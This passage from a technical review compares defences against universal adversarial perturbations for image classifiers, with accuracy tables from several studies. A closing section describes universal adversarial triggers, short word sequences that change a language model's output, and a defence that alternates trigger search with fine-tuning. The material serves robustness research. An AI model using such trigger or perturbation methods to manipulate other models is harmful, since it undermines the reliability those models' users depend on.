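Most of the signal is gone once the base set reaches 32 images, although the motifs only become obvious in larger sets. The 19.1 per cent at $K=256$ is consistent with the 23.2 per cent for fully universal perturbations, because the networks in this series all used one fixed combination of training settings.

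Park and colleagues tested whether optimising over two images just gives each image half the perturbation, because the two share the size limit. When they gave single images a limit of 3.0 instead of 6.0, accuracy was 76.6 per cent, far above the 57.1 per cent for pairs of images with the full limit. They conclude that optimising over several images produces a different kind of perturbation, perhaps because the non-robust features of different images interact.

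Larger base sets also mean fewer distinct perturbations. If each base set gets its own perturbation, the roughly 78,000 training images of ImageNet-M10 get about 78,000 perturbations at $K=1$ but about 300 at $K=256$. The fall in accuracy could therefore be due to the lack of variety rather than to universality.

Park and colleagues were aware of a similar problem in their main test, where all images in a batch shared one universal perturbation because computing one for every image would have required too much computation. Using more distinct perturbations raised accuracy only marginally, and making them more visually varied also had little effect. They give no figures for either check, but a marginal gain can hardly explain a gap of 51 percentage points.

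Restricting the source images made little difference either. Accuracy was 23.9 per cent with universal perturbations computed on images of a single class, such as dogs, and 27.1 per cent with those computed on a single sub-class, such as terriers, compared with 23.2 per cent for mixed images. Even perturbations that only have to work on one sub-class are thus much closer to universal ones than to image-specific ones.

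### What this says about shared content

By a rough calculation, adding a second collection of perturbations with equally common but unrelated cues would raise accuracy from 23.2 to 34 per cent. This assumes that the new network correctly classifies every test image containing a cue it has learned, and guesses on the rest. The first collection's cues would then cover about 15 per cent of the images, and both collections together would cover 27 per cent. A marginal gain is much smaller than this, so the extra perturbations probably repeated cues already in the collection, or added cues too weak for the network to learn.

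But the original collection already had a different perturbation for every batch, so the check shows that adding more brings little that is new. It doesn't show that any two perturbations contain the same cues, because a large, diverse collection could already cover the available variety.

The visual variety is harder to interpret, because Park and colleagues do not specify how they produced it and only refer to an appendix that describes both the orthogonality penalty and the sub-class targets. If they used the penalty, a small effect would be unsurprising, because the penalty mostly moved the motifs, and the random crops, rotations and horizontal flips in training already did that. If they used sub-class targets, the result would be more surprising, because an ostrich's neck and a finch's colours should be different cues for "bird". It would suggest that patterns can look distinct to a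 person without teaching a network much more.

A new network's accuracy also doesn't measure what people can learn from the perturbations. A researcher would learn something about the classifier from a collection that reveals a second motif for "feline", even if the motif is too rare in real photographs to improve test accuracy.

### Training on a fixed pool

The simplest way to defend a model with a varied collection of perturbations is to add them to its training images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and then trained the network for five more epochs (passes through the training data). Each training image had a 50 per cent chance of receiving one of these perturbations, chosen at random. They kept the perturbation's direction but scaled it for each image to the smallest strength that fooled the network, because this led to less overfitting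 than adding it at full strength.

They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network. Its fooling rate was 76.2 per cent, down from 93.7 per cent before retraining. When they computed another pool of ten perturbations for the retrained network and repeated the process, the fooling rate was 80.0 per cent. Further rounds did not lower the rate below 76.2 per cent.

The curvature explanation suggests that ten perturbations may have been too few, because an attacker can use the many directions that the pool leaves out. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* suggests instead that the network overfits to a pool that stays fixed while the network's weights change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not try one perturbation or a hundred, so their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

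This result does not contradict that of Akhtar and colleagues, whose rectifier also worked against perturbations outside its training set. Those perturbations came from the same unchanged classifier as the ones it had learned from, whereas the new perturbation in the VGG-F experiment targeted the network after retraining. A fixed pool of perturbations may therefore represent the original network's weaknesses quite well but help little once retraining has changed them.

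Shafahi and colleagues raise a related concern about the rectifier. Attackers have easily got around similar defences against image-specific perturbations once they knew a second network was cleaning the images.

### One perturbation that keeps changing

Universal adversarial training avoids the fixed pool. Shafahi and colleagues treat training as a contest between the network's weights $w$, which should make the loss small, and a universal perturbation, which should make it large:

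$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(w,x_i+\delta).$$

They do not compute a perturbation from scratch at every step. For each batch, they update the weights once and then update the same perturbation once,

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\in B}[\nabla_\delta\,\ell(w,x+\delta)]\big)\Big).$$

On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network classified only 9.2 per cent of images correctly under attack with a universal perturbation. Universal adversarial training raised this to 91.8 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 95.2 to 93.5 per cent. For an AlexNet on ImageNet, the same training raised accuracy under attack from 3.9 to 42.0 per cent and lowered accuracy on clean images from 56.4 to 49.5 per cent.

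The method uses only one perturbation at a time, so a strong defence evidently doesn't need a large pool. But that perturbation can change quickly. Each step is as large as the size limit, so a pixel value can go from $-\varepsilon$ to zero in one batch and to $+\varepsilon$ in the next, and two batches could in principle reverse the whole pattern. Over the 80,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, the network could have encountered many different patterns in turn, though Shafahi and colleagues did not measure this.

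Networks trained with a plain gradient step as the update rule remained relatively vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the weaker attack. Smaller changes between batches could also have contributed.

They also computed the gradients for the weights and the perturbation in one backward pass, which halved the training time to about that of normal training. Accuracy under attack fell to 86.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and to 28.3 per cent for AlexNet on ImageNet. Both versions use a single perturbation, so the size of the collection can't explain the difference of nearly 14 percentage points on ImageNet. The difference may come from the full version's extra computation or from the order of its updates, because it updates the perturbation using the new weights.

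Ordinary adversarial training, with a separate perturbation for every image, took about four times as much computation as the full version. Its accuracy was 87.25 per cent on clean images and 86.1 per cent under attack. Both figures were lower than for universal adversarial training, but the attack reduced accuracy by only about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7. Image-specific perturbations protected the network well enough, but they reduced its accuracy on clean images much more than universal ones did.

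### One perturbation for each class

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, argue that a single perturbation inevitably lacks diverse directions. They began by observing that a universal perturbation does not affect all classes equally. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy for every class except "bird".

Their method keeps one perturbation for each class and adds it to the training images of that class. "Class" here means the image's correct label, not an attacker's chosen target, so the perturbation for "bird" is trained to make the network misclassify birds as any other class. As in the version of universal adversarial training that needs less computation, one backward pass computes the gradients for the weights and all the perturbations.

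Benz and colleagues compared the method with their own implementation of universal adversarial training.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy under attack, single perturbation (%) | Accuracy under attack, one per class (%) | Clean accuracy, single / one per class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.5 | 93.0 | 93.7 / 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 89.8 | 94.8 | 94.4 / 94.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 69.7 / 70.3 |
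| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 71.8 | 74.0 | 76.0 / 77.1 |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 85.0 | 89.8 / 89.2 |
| ImageNet-10, Wide-ResNet | 81.3 | 90.4 | 89.0 / 91.0 |

These are the best results in favour of variety. The perturbations change throughout training in both methods, so the gain doesn't come only from changing them, and the additional perturbations take little computation. Shafahi and colleagues had reported 91.8 per cent for the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a single perturbation. The gain there is therefore 3 percentage points using their figure and 5 using the figures of Benz and colleagues.

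But besides being more numerous, the perturbations each specialise in one class, which forces the network to defend classes that a single common perturbation would attack only weakly. The classes with relatively low accuracy under attack, such as "bird", "cat", "deer" and "dog", improved the most. Separating the effect of variety from that of specialisation would require a test with ten perturbations assigned to images at random, which Benz and colleagues do not report.

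The CIFAR-100 results also suggest that the number of perturbations is not decisive. The method used a hundred perturbations there, but the gains were only 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points. The perturbations may have been less universal because each update depended on only one or two images. A batch of 128 images, for example, contains on average just over one image per class in CIFAR-100, compared with about 13 in CIFAR-10.

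### Fewer perturbations per batch, but more universal ones

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen varied the number of perturbations without changing the amount of computation. In their method, shared adversarial training, they divide a batch into groups of $s$ images and compute one perturbation per group from scratch, using a few steps of projected gradient descent. With $s=1$, this is ordinary adversarial training.

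They justify this with a chain of inequalities. Let $\rho^{(s)}$ be the expected loss when each group of $s$ images has the worst possible perturbation for that group, and let $\rho_{\text{uni}}$ be the expected loss under the worst universal perturbation. For a batch of $d$ images,

$$\rho^{(1)}\ \ge\ \rho^{(2)}\ \ge\ \rho^{(4)}\ \ge\dots\ge\ \rho^{(d)}\ \ge\ \rho_{\text{uni}} .$$

A perturbation that has to work on more images can do less damage to each one. Training with larger groups therefore minimises a quantity closer to the loss a universal attacker could cause.

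The researchers split batches of 128 images into groups of 1, 8 or 64, with one perturbation per group, giving 128, 16 or 2 perturbations per batch. They measured robustness as the smallest ℓ∞ limit, on a scale from 0 to 255, at which they could find a universal perturbation that made a CIFAR-10 network wrong on 75 per cent of the images. This limit was 14.9 without a defence. Groups of 64 raised it to 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy, and to 44.1 if clean accuracy could fall from 93.25 to 90 per cent.

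At the same clean accuracy, ordinary adversarial training was worse by about 5 units, and groups of eight did about as well as single images. All versions took 189 seconds per epoch. So with equal computation and equally fresh perturbations, two per batch protected the model better than 128. The 128 were probably more varied, but each could be tailored to the details of one image, which a universal attacker can't do.

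Fewer perturbations worked better in this comparison, but it did not test variety among perturbations that are equally universal. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found diminishing returns beyond groups of 64, so going from two perturbations per batch to one seems to matter little.

The advantage also appeared on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with larger images. The network labels every pixel, and the attacker wants it to output a chosen scene regardless of the input. The smallest successful perturbation that the researchers found had a size of 19.9 for the undefended network, 62.5 after ordinary adversarial training and 111.7 after shared adversarial training, which here used one perturbation for each batch of five images. But to keep performance on clean images similar, the researchers set the size limit during training to 30 for shared perturbations and 8 for ordinary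 ones. The larger limit may explain some of the difference.

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* also tests the 2017 pool method and fictitious play, a defence that collects universal perturbations for successive versions of the network during training. Both gave a worse combination of accuracy and robustness than every version of adversarial training, including the ordinary one. They were also much slower, at 3,118 and 3,840 seconds per epoch. The extra computation and growing collection of perturbations did not make up for the other differences between the methods. Keeping old perturbations may not help much if the network has already learned to resist them.

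### A defence based on hidden-layer entropy

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, defend networks without computing any universal perturbations. They apply the softmax formula to the activations of a hidden layer, which turns them into numbers $p_k$ that sum to one, and compute the entropy

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k .$$

Entropy is high when many neurons are about equally active and low when a few dominate. With four equally active neurons, it is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If one has an activation of 5 and the other three have zero, it is 0.12.

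In the networks that Sun and colleagues examined, universal perturbations lowered the entropy, most clearly in the deepest layers. A perturbed photograph had an entropy close to that of the perturbation alone. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the perturbation dominates the image, and Sun and colleagues take it to mean that a few strong features determine the prediction.

During training, they therefore change each clean image slightly, in the direction that lowers the entropy of a late layer, and teach the network to label the altered image correctly. A second loss term preserves accuracy on clean images. The procedure needs at most 5 per cent of the training data and took 19 minutes on average.

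Across seven networks, the average attack success rate of targeted universal perturbations fell from 79.4 to 2.8 per cent, and clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points. But the main experiments appear to use perturbations made for the original networks, which is an easier test than computing new ones for the defended networks. For this reason, and because the VGG-F experiment used an untargeted attack, the 2.8 per cent is not comparable with that experiment's 76.2 per cent fooling rate.

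Sun and colleagues compared their method with several others, including fine-tuning on ten precomputed perturbations for a target class the defender already knew. The results below are averages over six networks.

| Training method | Attack success rate (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Change in clean accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten precomputed universal perturbations | 22.3 | 47.6 | 0.0 |
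| New targeted perturbation for each image | 16.7 | 46.4 | −10.4 |
| New untargeted perturbation for each image | 45.5 | 29.5 | −16.8 |
| TRADES, an established form of adversarial training | 2.2 | 81.6 | −11.0 |

Democratic Training also makes a new perturbation for each image, so it has far more variety than a pool of ten. That variety is not sufficient, because the methods in the second and third rows also made new perturbations, with the same number of steps, yet left the attack more successful. The perturbations' effect inside the network seems to matter more than their number. The fixed pool even gave slightly higher accuracy under attack than the new targeted perturbations.

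Another defence in the comparison, selective feature regeneration, adds layers to the network and trains them on 25 computed universal perturbations and 2,000 synthetic ones, the largest collection among these defences. It reduced the attack success rate to 1.1 per cent, but accuracy under attack was only 46.8 per cent. Since the method also changes the network's design, its result can't show whether 2,000 synthetic perturbations work better than 20.

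### A growing collection for text

A brief search found only one defence from 2026 in which the number of universal attacks grows during training, and it concerns text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) covers triggers, which are short sequences of words that change a language model's output when added to many different inputs. The defence alternates between finding triggers and fine-tuning the model on texts that contain them, with up to five epochs per round.

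The model became increasingly robust over 100 rounds, which took about two hours, though its accuracy fluctuated a lot between rounds. Fine-tuning on the altered texts alone worked better than fine-tuning on both the altered and original texts. The paper suggests that the triggers help by making the training data more diverse.

But each round added more training as well as new triggers, and the search for those triggers used the latest version of the model. Any of these could have caused the improvement. The 2017 experiment on VGG-F also alternated between attack and retraining, but brought no improvement after the first round. It computed a new pool for each round, whereas the text defence seems to add new triggers to the old ones, so keeping the old triggers may have helped. It is equally possible that text models respond differently, or that the image experiment needed more rounds.
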